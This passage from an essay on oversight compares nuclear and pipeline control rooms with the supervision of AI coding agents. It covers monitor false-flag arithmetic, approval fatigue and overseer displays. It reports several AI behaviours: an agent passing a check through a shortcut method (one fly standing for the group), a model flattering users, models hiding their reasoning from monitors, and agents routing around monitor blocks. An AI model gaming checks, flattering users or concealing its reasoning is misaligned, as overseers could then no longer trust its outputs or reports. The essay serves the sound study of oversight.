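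Operators also use that knowledge to decide where to look next. Boring and colleagues compare operators to wolves when they hunt for information and to spiders when they wait for it to arrive. Alarms suit operators who wait, and the researchers worry that more automated analysis will push operators towards waiting and deprive them of the searching that keeps them aware of the plant's condition. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it agrees with what the Canadian team saw.

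Boring and colleagues also observe that operators often know when a suspect component is making the plant behave unusually, but that this knowledge rarely becomes part of standard operations. They suggest that software could recover some of it indirectly, for instance by detecting that an operator keeps checking the same system, which may mean something is wrong with it.

### Who finds faults first

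Incidents can show that people sometimes notice a fault before the instruments do, but not how often. Some counts exist for American pipelines, which controllers monitor remotely through a computer system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). *Leak Detection Study* (Shaw, Phillips and colleagues, 2012) examined incidents that companies had reported to the federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA, between January 2010 and July 2012. Slides that PHMSA (2012) presented before the final report break down 141 incidents on gas transmission lines by who first identified them.

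Local staff and contractors found 40 of the 141 incidents, and ground or air patrols found another 12. Members of the public reported 38, emergency responders reported 4, and outsiders who caused the accidents reported 15. The control room identified 22, or 16%, of which 21 were found through leak-detection software or SCADA data and 1 by a controller. The slides list the remaining 10 as "other". SEJ's *Study Finds Flaws in Pipeline Leak Detection Systems* (2012), citing the New York Times, reports that control rooms identified 17% of leaks in hazardous-liquid lines and less than 1% in the gas distribution lines that serve homes and businesses. It doesn't state how many leaks either percentage covers.

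People outside the control room were therefore the first to notice at least 109 of the 141 gas transmission incidents. But few of them probably needed much skill. An excavator driver who has just broken a gas pipe, for example, does not have to interpret subtle cues. A pipeline also runs for many miles past people who may smell or hear a leak, whereas few people pass a tank inside a nuclear plant. The instruments were not very good either. Shaw and colleagues write that ordinary pressure and flow monitoring catches large ruptures at best, and that companies strongly prefer methods that use equipment they already have. The counts may also understate the control room's role, because a leak that a controller catches early is more likely to stay too small to report.

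INGAA (2012), the trade association for gas transmission companies, complained that the draft study concentrated on SCADA and leak-detection software and ignored the other means of detection in its own data. It wanted the study to analyse detection by staff, patrols and the public too. The association had a financial interest, because its members would have to pay for new detection systems, but the complaint is reasonable. A company that measures only what its instruments detect cannot know how much detection it loses when it cuts patrols. A company that runs AI agents could similarly record whether a monitor, a test, the overseer or a customer first detected each fault.

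### Agent work that looks complete

Unlike a leak on the floor, an agent's mistake may not be visible, because the agent can still deliver a tidy result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society at a computational biology laboratory. Scientists there give coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, small research tasks and then examine the outputs, traces and logs.

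In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies near a small light to compare how fast they moved with the light on and off. The laboratory's practice is to calculate averages for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used one fly with a lot of data to represent the group. By chance, this fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the agent's numbers fell within the permitted tolerance and it passed. The same method would have given a wrong result with a less typical fly. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

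Another task was to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as stance, with the foot on the ground, or swing, with the foot in the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, starts with a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in opposition, something has already gone wrong. The reactor operator makes a similar check when he expects a value to follow the power. But Ryo also described an error that the plot may not reveal. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs, and the legs still alternate on the plot. A test on a short clip with known labels would probably catch this mistake more reliably than an expert glancing at the plot.

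Passi and Singh argue that an effective overseer needs adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and the chance to intervene in time when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is little help to someone who cannot tell when to press it. In the agent systems Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly provided for intervention and sometimes for control, and gave less attention to knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. The evidence comes from a few cases in one laboratory and does not include a count of how many runs went wrong, but it shows that an acceptable output can hide an unacceptable method.

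They advise builders to show users selected cues that are useful for the task, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. This would reduce the noise, but whoever selects the cues has to guess in advance what might go wrong, and tacit noticing starts from cues that nobody selected. Ryo's plot is a possible compromise because it displays the underlying data, so an expert may notice something its designer did not anticipate.

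A summary written by the agent gives the reader less chance to notice trouble early. Klein and colleagues predicted that people who receive a computer's appraisal of a situation would be slower to detect early signs of trouble than people who assess it themselves. They mention a simulator study in which airline pilots had to accept or reject recommendations from the flight deck's automation. The pilots often failed to notice that a recommendation conflicted with safe operation, because they could not anticipate how it would affect the aircraft's later configuration. A developer answering an approval prompt has much the same difficulty anticipating the later effects of an agent's action.

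Even when people notice trouble, they may not be able to act on it. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to the account OpenAI published in May 2025, some expert testers had felt before the release that the model was slightly off, but the formal evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. None of the release tests specifically measured flattery. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

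The reactor operator who distrusted a value could stop the power increase himself. The testers had to persuade someone else, as did a nurse in Klein and colleagues' collection. She thought a premature baby's fine tremors were seizures, but the doctors disagreed. She recorded the tremors and saw that they were growing stronger and that the baby's oxygen level dropped with each one. By the third night she had convinced a physician to order tests, which revealed severe bleeding. Her notes gave the doctors something to assess besides her feeling. Judging how much weight OpenAI should have given its testers is harder without knowing how often testers had felt the same about models that turned out well.

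### What automated monitors might notice

Software may be able to do much of this noticing better than people can. A monitor can read every step of every run, and its performance doesn't decline towards the end of a night shift. Software can also learn tacit knowledge. Programs trained on photographs now recognise faces, although nobody has listed for them the features that Polanyi's witness could not describe. A model trained on enormous amounts of code and discussion of errors may well respond to signs of trouble that no engineer has written down. It also has better material to learn from than plant software does, because operators' suspicions rarely enter the record, while agents leave detailed traces and a developer's later corrections show where the trouble was.

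In Anthropic's experiment, its software blocked a dangerous command far more often than paid testers did, which supports part of this case. But the software was there to block that kind of action. There is much less evidence about faults outside a monitor's instructions. In the biology laboratory, a crude automatic check compared only the final numbers, so it passed the agent that relied on a single fly. An AI monitor that read the code and had the laboratory's method might have caught the shortcut, but someone would have had to supply the method and ask for the comparison. Claude Code's classifier likewise never examines the retailer's faulty line. Both checks were assigned too narrow a task, so they provide little evidence of what a capable model could detect.

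The retailer could ask a monitor to report anything odd, but it would then have to deal with many harmless oddities, much as plant operators do with alarms. The monitor would also need local knowledge. Canadian operators could interpret a strange reading because they knew which equipment was out for repair. A monitor could learn what a blank delivery date means from old orders or the warehouse's messages, but Claude Code's classifier does not receive the results of the agent's lookups. This restriction protects it from hostile text but also removes cues. A monitor trained much like the agent may also share the agent's assumption that a blank date is only a formatting problem.

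Monitors that rely on an agent's written reasoning are also weaker when the agent leaves reasoning out. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Losing it is like losing instruments from a control panel, and it affects human readers as much as software. The effect depends on the fault, though, since the agent's reliance on one fly would be in its code even if it had written down no reasoning.

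### Reading traces at random

Overseers could also read a random sample of traces, including some that no monitor has flagged, but this takes time. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about half an hour to read it, and nearly ten hours to read 20 logs of that length.

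How much this achieves depends on how common the fault is and who reads the traces. Suppose a fault occurs in a proportion *p* of an agent's runs, and a reader who sees it recognises it with probability *d*. The chance of catching it at least once in *n* randomly chosen traces is 1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*. If the fault occurs in 20% of runs and the reader recognises it half the time, 20 traces give a chance of 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If it occurs in only 1% of runs, the same 20 traces give about 10%. Sampling is therefore likely to reveal an agent's habits, such as letting one fly stand for the group, but will usually miss rare accidents. It would be unlikely to help with the retailer's migration, which happens once.

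Overseers who read unflagged traces can also estimate what the monitor misses from the faults they find. They learn what ordinary work looks like, which they would never learn from flagged traces alone. Klein and colleagues consider this sense of what is typical to be the baseline experienced people use to detect anomalies.

Who reads the traces may matter more than how many are read. A biologist would probably object to the single fly, and someone from the warehouse might notice the blank dates at once. For a programmer who knows neither subject, *d* could be close to zero, in which case reading more traces would hardly help.

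## Keeping alarms and displays usable

Control-room operators adapt their instruments after the designers deliver them, a practice Roth calls "finishing the design". At both plants in the first Canadian study, operators removed or reduced meaningless changes on the panels, made important information stand out, and created information that the designers had not intended.

Operators can do some of this by adjusting the alarms. Carvalho and colleagues mention that the Canadian operators changed set points and alarm levels to cope with the limits of their panels. Operators can also change an alarm limit to create a reminder. For instance, an operator filling a tank could set the alarm just below the level he wants and do other work until it sounds. The alarm would then mean that the job was nearly finished, rather than that something had gone wrong.

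O'Hara, Brown and colleagues interviewed operators at another plant, outside the United States, for *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety* (2002), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on the work of finding and arranging displays. In *Site Visit #1*, an appendix to that report, a senior operator explains that most experienced operators call up a preferred set of displays at the start of a shift, out of more than 1,100, and usually leave them on the screens. Before a small change in power, they may open a graph of reactor power and rescale it to the lower values they expect. They can also build their own graphs, known at the plant as dummy trends. If the computer already stores the history of the chosen value, the graph shows it at once. Otherwise the graph starts empty, and pressing the refresh key erases whatever it has plotted.

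When a value hovers around its alarm limit and keeps setting the alarm off, these operators may raise the limit, but only with the shift supervisor's approval and a written record. To change menus or on-screen controls, they must use the formal engineering process. So the plant requires stricter approval for changes that could do more damage. These accounts describe what operators may do and usually do, but not how often they do it or whether doing so has ever hidden a fault.

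### Changing an alarm and disabling a safeguard

Suppose a tank has an alarm at 80% full and an interlock that stops the filling pump at 95%. The level is hovering around 80%, so the operators raise the alarm limit to 85%. If the level then rises by one percentage point a minute, the alarm gives them 10 minutes to act before the pump stops, instead of 15. The alarm still sounds if the level keeps rising, and the pump still stops. Switching the alarm off would remove the warning, and bypassing the interlock would let the tank overflow.

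The distinction holds only if the alarm and the automatic protection work independently. At the Brazilian plant they shared signals, which caused trouble on the night of the shutdown.

### The instrument tests

Technicians had to test some of the Brazilian plant's instruments during the shutdown. The schedule placed the tests just after the reactor trip, at 23:30, but the test procedure required a cold reactor, and cooling takes at least six hours after a trip. When a technician asked whether he could start, the supervisor told him that the reactor would not be cold until about five in the morning, and sent him to find out which conditions the test really needed.

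The technician returned five minutes later without a clear answer. He began to explain how the test would affect the limitation system, but the foreman interrupted to say that he didn't care whether that system was on, because the reactor was already shut down. The supervisor authorised the tests and sent the technician out of the control room. Nobody had established why the procedure required a cold reactor. Carvalho and colleagues point out that the requirement might have been there to get valid results or to avoid disturbing the ongoing cooling.

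Alarms started to sound almost at once. Carvalho and colleagues explain in their later article that the alarm system was not designed to suppress signals according to whether the plant was starting up, running or shutting down. The supervisor joked that they were at risk of a trip, although the reactor had already tripped. He then complained about the noise and proposed turning the alarm off inside its equipment rack. The crew did this, against the rules, because it was the only way to stop the sound.

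The researchers defend silencing the buzzer on the grounds that the reactor was shut down and the alarms were distracting the crew. This is only partly convincing, because the buzzer announced every alarm, so the crew also lost the audible warning of any fault unrelated to the tests. They presumably still had the lit tiles on the desk and the list of alarms on a screen, but someone had to look at them to notice a new alarm.

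Silencing the alarms did not fix the more serious problem, which was that the tests were also causing false blocks in important systems. This happened because the automation used the same signals as the alarms. The affected systems included the one that removes residual heat, which nuclear fuel continues to give off after a reactor shuts down. The reactor operator said they could not tell whether the blocks came from the tests or from a real fault.

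At two in the morning, under pressure from the other operators, the supervisor stopped the tests. He tried again at four, when heat removal was running, but the same problems returned and he stopped the tests again at 5:15. The reactor did not reach the cold state until about seven. The supervisor later told the researchers that he should not have authorised the tests, and that he had accepted the challenge because the plant could be down for so little time.

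Turning off the buzzer made the room more bearable, but the crew couldn't trust their instruments again until the tests stopped. The other operators seem to have realised this before the supervisor did. The record doesn't show whether the plant was ever in danger.

### Rules for alarms that call for no action

A nuisance alarm is one, correct or spurious, that requires no action in the plant's current state. Many plants have written rules for handling such alarms, so part of what the Brazilian crew improvised is assigned work elsewhere. The *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a training manual from the US nuclear regulator (NRC), describes typical rules at American nuclear plants.

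If a test or repair is going to set off an alarm, the person in charge of the work warns the crew. When the alarm sounds, the operator silences it, reports it as expected and checks that no other alarm has arrived with it. If an alarm is unexpected, the operator has to consult the written procedure for it, check other instruments to see whether it is real, and normally carry out the prescribed actions even if the alarm has since cleared.

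Once the unit supervisor decides that a repeating alarm is a nuisance, operators no longer have to report it or look up the response each time. If they cannot remove the cause quickly, they should disable the alarm. The plant then treats it as defeated, a category that also covers stuck or broken alarms. Somebody has to assess what the crew can no longer detect and, where appropriate, arrange a substitute, such as reading the value at the equipment at fixed intervals. The plant also tracks the defect and assigns the repair a priority.

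The NRC warns operators to check especially carefully for other alarms while a nuisance alarm is active, because people naturally assume that each new sound comes from the alarm they already know about. The Brazilian crew had this problem with perhaps dozens of signals, enough to fill the room with noise. A list of expected alarms might have helped them, but somebody would have had to work out what the tests did to a hot reactor to write it, and that might well have led them to postpone the tests.

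The process industries have had guidance on alarms since 1999. Chemical Processing's *When Alarms Stop Warning and Start Failing* describes a central requirement of two standards, EEMUA 191 and ISA 18.2, that every alarm should call for a distinct action by the operator. In 1994, an explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. *User interfaces should empower operators* (Labs, 2005) reports that investigators found too many alarms there, with poor priorities. Yet plant staff still object when a consultant proposes deleting an alarm for which nobody can name an action. They may be right in some cases, since an alarm that seemed useless for years could matter in an accident, but operators have to deal with it every time it sounds.

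### The arithmetic of rare faults

Even a good monitor produces mostly false flags when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. An automated monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 9 harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

In general, if a proportion *h* of actions are harmful, and the monitor flags a proportion *c* of those and a proportion *f* of the rest, then the share of flags that are correct is *hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*). The following table keeps *c* at 90% and varies *h* and *f*.

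| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Harmless actions wrongly flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 509 | 2% |
| 10 | 1% | 109 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 49 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 19 | 47% |
| 1 | 1% | 101 | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 189 | 48% |

Cutting the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the share of flags that are correct from 8% to 47%. Catching every harmful action would raise it only to 9%, though it would also stop the one in ten that is otherwise missed. At a false-flag rate of 0.4%, which Anthropic measured for an earlier version of Claude Code's classifier, about four in five flags would still be false.

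The share of flags that are correct also falls when the agent improves. If a new model takes one harmful action in 10,000 instead of ten, about one in a hundred of the same monitor's flags will be correct. The overseer would reasonably expect each flag to be false and would probably read it less carefully, even though the monitor is no worse.

### Approval fatigue

Asking a person to approve every action is like running a monitor that flags everything. If 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, the person sees 999 harmless requests for each harmful one, and would approve 99.9% of requests even if they refused every harmful action and nothing else. At the 97% approval rate Anthropic reports for Claude Code, users would refuse 300 of the 10,000 requests, at least 290 of them for reasons other than harm, such as not wanting an edit. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, in which about one in seven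 refused a clearly dangerous command, is better evidence of inattention than the approval rate.

Developers of agents have responded mainly by asking people less often. Claude Code and Codex now leave most approvals to software and usually send refusals back to the agent, so a false flag makes extra work for the agent rather than the user. If the monitor in the example sent all 109 flagged actions to people who refused dangerous commands as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop only one or two of the nine harmful actions. If it blocked all 109 itself, it would stop all nine, and the agent would have to work around about 100 needless refusals. That seems worthwhile for most coding tasks, but less clearly so when an agent runs unattended and skips a harmless but necessary step. Users may also pay little attention to blocks that the agent gets around without help, so they may not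 learn that the monitor needs adjusting.

### Redesigning what the overseer sees

Fewer interruptions help an overseer only if they can find the mistakes in what remains. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better display of an agent's work would help. Its three studies each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, who used Magentic-UI, a system for supervising an agent that operates a web browser. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

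In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. Ordering a pizza went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, collecting a website's tuna appetizers in five of 10, and calculating a family's savings from annual aquarium passes in 10 of 12. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent estimated the child's price because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed this, but none got the correct answer. Participants found the display wordy and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing the moment something happened.

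The researchers then made three shorter displays by hand and asked people to judge finished answers. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written summary linked claims to screenshots, and a specification listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. But participants' explanations suggest that the flowchart did poorly because it showed the steps without the details that contained the error. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable.

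For the third study, the team linked the specification to the full record and compared this new display with the old one. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. They were right 73% of the time with the old display and 77% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48, which is too small to show that the new display improved accuracy. They correctly rejected wrong answers faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display and 3.6 with the old.

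Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to this confidence. They had filled in the specification from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a tick. A control-room indicator has a similar flaw if it shows the command sent to a valve instead of the valve's position.

The study was small, and participants could use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. The study probably also made both displays look more effective than they would be in normal use, because participants knew they were looking for errors and half of the answers contained one. Someone who sees one error in a thousand answers is likely to check less carefully.

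Three participants asked to edit the requirements and assumptions and have the agent act on the changes, much as operators adapt their panels. Three disagreed with assumptions the agent had made. Participants in the earlier studies had also wanted to see what the agent had looked for and failed to find. For the furniture retailer, a list of assumptions could have shown how the agent filled in the blank delivery dates, and someone from the warehouse could have corrected that assumption in a sentence. But the list would have included it only if whoever or whatever wrote the list recognised the date as an assumption.

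### Who may retune a monitor

Overseers can already change some of what stops an agent, for instance by writing their own permission rules. They have less control over how the agent's work is displayed to them, although they can ask for extra checks. The retailer's developer could have asked the agent to graph orders by delivery date before and after the migration. A tall spike on the day of the migration would have been hard to miss. Such a graph would be the equivalent of a dummy trend and requires no change to the monitor. But someone has to think of watching delivery dates, so people who know the work should be able to add signals even if they do not run the agent.

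Deciding whether to make a monitor less sensitive requires evidence beyond its flags. Suppose the retailer changes the monitor in the example so that it wrongly flags 50 harmless actions instead of 100, but catches eight harmful actions instead of nine. The share of correct flags rises from 8% to 14%, but the number of harmful actions that get through doubles from one to two. An overseer who reads only the flags would see the improvement and miss the added harm, so the overseer also has to check actions that the monitor allowed.

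Ordinary use produces too few harmful actions to settle the matter quickly. If a monitor catches nine out of ten, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The retailer would do better to insert many more than ten known dangerous actions into a test copy and compare the monitor's catch rate before and after the change. This would still reveal little about kinds of harm that nobody thought to insert.

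Letting overseers tune their monitors also lets them silence warnings. The Brazilian crew silenced every alarm to get rid of those from the tests, and many Claude Code sessions start with approval prompts bypassed. People interrupted by a warning have a reason to call it a nuisance, especially near a deadline. However, forbidding changes does not keep people attentive. A user who is not allowed to switch off a prompt can still approve it without reading it, which leaves a record that looks like careful oversight.

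A better arrangement might follow the plant in NRC's interviews, where operators could add a graph freely but needed a supervisor's approval to raise an alarm limit. People overseeing an AI agent could add displays and tighten rules on their own, but to loosen a rule they would need a second person's approval, a written reason and some substitute check. They might have no power to change rules against the worst actions, such as deleting the production database, much as changes to the plant's controls had to go through engineering.

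Stricter rules can also produce more false flags. Chemical Processing describes a unit that had an accident. It had more than twice as many alarms as its sister unit, and some were behind the main panel, where operators could not see them. Anyone who adds a warning should therefore be able to say what the overseer should do about it. If they can't, a display that people can consult when they want to is probably better.

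A second approver is also hard to find for a developer who works alone. An expiry date could partly substitute for one. Permission to run migrations on the live database tonight would expire in the morning, and the developer would have to decide again before the next migration.

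## Handling situations the procedures do not cover

Nuclear operators have to follow written procedures, but sometimes doing so would be impossible or unwise because the procedures don't cover the situation, are wrong, or conflict with each other. When the procedures don't cover the situation, the crew has to devise a response. A wrong instruction is often harder to deal with, because someone first has to notice the error, and it looks just like the correct steps around it. When instructions conflict, the crew can tell that something is wrong, but not which document to believe. The Brazilian crew found conflicting instructions about when to do the instrument tests.

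The furniture retailer's migration also ran into a conflict, because staff marked collections by leaving the date blank and the table does not allow blank dates. A programmer who saw the conflict could resolve it easily, for instance by adding a column that marks orders for collection. The agent resolved it by filling in a date, apparently without recognising that there was anything to decide.

### Deciding, stopping and asking

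Handling an exception means working out what the situation requires and doing it. Falling back to a safe state, such as a shutdown, prevents harm for the time being but doesn't settle what the situation requires. Escalation passes that question to someone else, who then has to handle it. Operators often combine all three, as the Brazilian crew did with the oscillating value.

The balance between procedures and operators' judgement has changed over the decades. *Evolution of Operations Culture* (Gould, 2008) looks back on Gould's twenty years as a licensed control-room supervisor in Canada. Operating manuals originally described the equipment at length but contained few procedures, so operators worked out what to do on the spot. This sometimes led to errors and damaged equipment, and step-by-step procedures reduced the mistakes. Later the industry began to insist on strict compliance, so it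 needed more and more procedures to cover different circumstances. Operators now have to consult engineers and other support staff when the procedures are not completely clear. Gould describes the result as a shift from diagnosing and acting immediately to defaulting to a known safe state and seeking technical advice. Gould acknowledges that the paper is an opinion piece, but it is a useful counter to the idea that operators were better off when they relied on their own judgement.

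Stopping works only if the process can wait. Even after a reactor trips, the crew has to keep cooling it while deciding what to do. The retailer's agent could safely pause before the website switches to the new database, because the old one would still be taking orders. If it paused halfway through the switch, some orders might go to each database, and the developer would have to sort those out as well as the original problem.

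### Emergencies in a simulator

Procedures are most prescriptive in emergencies, so emergencies are a good place to look for what procedures leave out. *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) covers two kinds of emergency, each run in two versions on the training simulators of two nuclear plants. Up to 11 crews took part at each plant, and the researchers analysed 38 runs. Some crews were working shifts at the time, while others were licensed administrative staff. The researchers filmed the runs and separated the actions that a procedure step required from those that crews took on their own initiative.

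In one emergency, high-pressure water leaks from the reactor's main circuit into the residual heat removal system, which normally operates at low pressure. A relief valve sends some of this water to a tank inside the containment building. The tank bursts and sets off radiation alarms there, so the accident looks like an ordinary leak inside containment. The crew's procedures then lead them to the instructions for an ordinary leak.

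At one plant, those instructions included a step to identify and isolate a leak, but didn't explain how. Crews traced the water using pipework diagrams and the alarm printout. Eight of the 11 crews found a single cause that explained all the symptoms. The evidence fitted two possible causes equally well, and the researchers accepted either. One crew suspected the right system but didn't work out what was wrong with it, and two concluded that there were two separate leaks.

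The other plant had a procedure for this kind of leak, but a crew could reach it only by finding radiation in the auxiliary building when they came to a particular step. The researchers timed the leak so that the radiation would usually appear after the crew had passed that step, and the rules for using the procedures gave the crew no reason to go back. Eight of the nine crews analysed therefore had no approved route to the instructions they needed, though three of the eight consulted them anyway. At least seven of the nine crews tried to isolate the heat exchanger through which water had begun to leak into another cooling system, but some were working through a list of possible sources, and not all had identified it as the cause.

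One of these crews got caught in a loop. With the emergency pumps running, the pressure rose slightly, which met the condition for moving on to a procedure that shut down all but one of the pumps. The pressure then fell, which sent the crew back to the start of the earlier procedure, where they had to turn the pumps on again. The shift's technical advisor realised that they would never reach the cooldown procedure this way and suggested leaving the pumps off, so that the pressure would not be rising when the crew next came to the step that had diverted them. The supervisors agreed. An expert later suggested that restarting the pumps and ignoring the diversion would have been better, though that would also have meant departing from the written criteria.

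### Right and wrong departures

The other emergency began with a loss of feedwater, which carries the reactor's heat away through the steam generators. A relief valve on the primary circuit also failed to close fully, and the procedures gave no guidance on finding that leak. In one version, the crews restored the feedwater by an unusual route and then had to return to the ordinary procedure for a reactor trip. A step in that procedure would have closed the valves they had just opened. All eight crews that reached the step left the valves open. One operator said, "We opened them intentionally, I am not going to close them again."

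A later step was much harder to judge. It required the crew to start safety injection, an emergency system that pumps water into the reactor, if pressure in the primary circuit was below a set limit. Starting it could have made them lose the feedwater again. The pressure was below the limit for all seven crews that reached this step. They all declined to start the system because they believed that their own cooling of the plant had lowered the pressure. Five of them were right. In the other two cases, the relief valve was still leaking and the reactor needed the water.

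One of those two crews started safety injection later, when its technical advisor noticed that the plant had met another criterion for it. The other crew had not found the leak when the simulation ended. Its failure is weak evidence about ordinary crews, because four of its five members knew the scenario beforehand and were deliberately not helping with the diagnosis. Still, crews had good reasons for the same decision in all seven cases, and it was wrong in two. The later criterion was valuable because it gave a mistaken crew another chance to notice its error.

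In the other version of this emergency, the feedwater never came back. Crews had a written caution that they might have to start safety injection themselves if conditions degraded. Most didn't realise that this left the decision to them, and few showed signs of weighing the benefit to the reactor against the delay in restoring feedwater. Most waited until the plant met a more explicit criterion.

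Roth and colleagues considered whether better procedures would remove the need for such judgement. Procedure writers could certainly add instructions to the step that only told crews to find a leak, but it would be harder to foresee every case in which a symptom appears a few minutes too late. The researchers accept that crews following these procedures by rote would eventually have avoided serious damage to the reactor core, which may be all that procedures need to achieve. But conditions would first have become significantly worse. In these scenarios, judgement mostly gave crews more time and a wider safety margin. That seems worth having, although the researchers built the gaps into the scenarios and so cannot say how often real emergencies contain them. In each scenario, about one crew in ten failed to identify the source of the problem.

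Some of this work was formally assigned. The guidance behind the emergency procedures warned that operators would need some judgement to avoid undoing a critical step, so its writers had given operators the task of spotting such steps without being able to list them. But nobody had asked the crews to reason their way out of a loop.

### Knowing why a rule exists

Operators can more easily decide whether a rule applies if they know its purpose. Carvalho and colleagues recorded another Brazilian crew preparing to test the primary circuit for leaks before a start-up. The test procedure required the crew to disconnect a pump electrically. The pump was already off, and its output valve was closed and locked. If they disconnected it, they would have to repeat a pump test that takes about eight hours, which the plant had completed the day before and had not scheduled again.

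The foreman tried to work out what the procedure's writer had been worried about. If the writer knew that the valve would be shut, blocking the pump as well might be redundant, or there might be another reason for it. The crew discussed this for about 20 minutes and checked the engineering diagrams, then decided to leave the pump connected. Carvalho and colleagues attribute the conflict to different specialists having written the operation manual, the test procedure and the task plan at different times.

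The crew handled this better than their colleagues handled the instrument tests, because they looked for the purpose of the rule and consulted evidence about the equipment. But they were still guessing at the author's reasons, and the eight hours they stood to save gave them a motive to find the precaution redundant. A sentence in the procedure explaining why the pump had to be disconnected could have settled the question quickly.

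In a simulator exercise, another crew had the opposite problem. They reduced the pressure in the primary circuit to 80 bar, as their emergency procedure required. The instructor stopped the exercise and told them they should first have checked a graph of pressure against temperature, even though the written step did not require this. Water at 80 bar boils at about 295 °C, so if the coolant is hotter than that, some of it will turn to steam when the pressure drops.

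The instructor was asking the operators to correct the procedure as they read it. They answered, in cruder language, that they would be in serious trouble if they didn't follow the procedures. They had been trained to comply, and the plant held them accountable if they did not. A crew that expects blame for every departure from procedure will sensibly follow a doubtful step, especially when it would have to defend its decision to people who already know the outcome.

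### Permission to depart from the rules

American law deals with part of this problem. Section 50.54(x) of the federal nuclear regulations allows a plant to depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications (the operating limits attached to the licence) in an emergency. The NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that, under section 50.54(y), the lowest-ranking person who may approve this is a licensed senior operator.

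A parallel rule in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, sets out the conditions for plants licensed under a newer part of the code. An action outside the licence must be reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety. There must also be no immediately apparent action within the licence that would protect the public adequately or equally well. The crew does not have to prove that no such action exists, which would be impossible in a hurry.

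Avoiding inconvenience is not enough to justify departing from a requirement. If compliance would only cause an unnecessary shutdown with no safety benefit, the plant's owner can ask the regulator not to enforce the requirement. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* calls this enforcement discretion. The regulator makes that decision because there is time to ask it, but in an emergency the decision is made by someone who knows the plant and can act at once.

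An equivalent rule would not have helped the Brazilian crew with their pump, since nobody was in danger. It might have reassured the crew in the simulator, although they could still have been blamed afterwards if their actions were judged not to be "reasonable". Neither crew could have used the rule to work out what to do, because it only establishes who may decide. Through training and licensing, the plant has to make sure operators know enough to make the decision.

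AI oversight rarely combines authority and qualification in this way. The retailer's developer has more freedom than a senior operator in one respect, because they can usually clear a block in Claude Code without an emergency, a licence or anyone else's agreement. But Claude Code doesn't verify that the developer understands the order system, and when the agent runs unattended, there may be nobody to exercise that authority.

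Robotaxi companies have come closer to naming such people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a US-based Event Response Team whose members are certified to coordinate with emergency services and manage what happens after a collision. Waymo's other remote assistants only respond to requests from the cars. The driving software can reject their advice, so it normally makes the final decision about an exception on the road. This protects passengers from a careless assistant, but it would work poorly when the assistant is right and the software is wrong.

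The retailer could adopt a modest version of the nuclear rule by naming one person in the warehouse and one in charge of the database. Either would be allowed to halt the migration or approve a departure from its written plan, and would record why. This would help only if the agent or somebody else told them about the blank dates.

### How many agents one person can answer

An overseer with the right authority may still be too busy to use it. People who study robot supervision use a formula called fan-out to estimate how many agents one person can oversee. If an agent works for *T* minutes between requests, and each request takes a person *t* minutes, one person can serve at most *T*/*t* + 1 agents, because while one agent is working, the person has time to answer *T*/*t* others.

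Suppose agents run for 30 minutes between requests and each request takes 3 minutes to answer. One person can then serve 30/3 + 1 = 11 agents, but only if the requests arrive in perfect rotation and the person does nothing else. In practice some requests would overlap. The table assumes that working times and answering times vary at random around averages of 30 and 3 minutes. The last column shows the wait if every agent asks at the same moment and each answer takes exactly 3 minutes.

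| Agents per person | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait in ordinary use | Longest wait if all ask at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 1.4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 66% | 3.3 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 11 | 84% | 6.4 minutes | 30 minutes |

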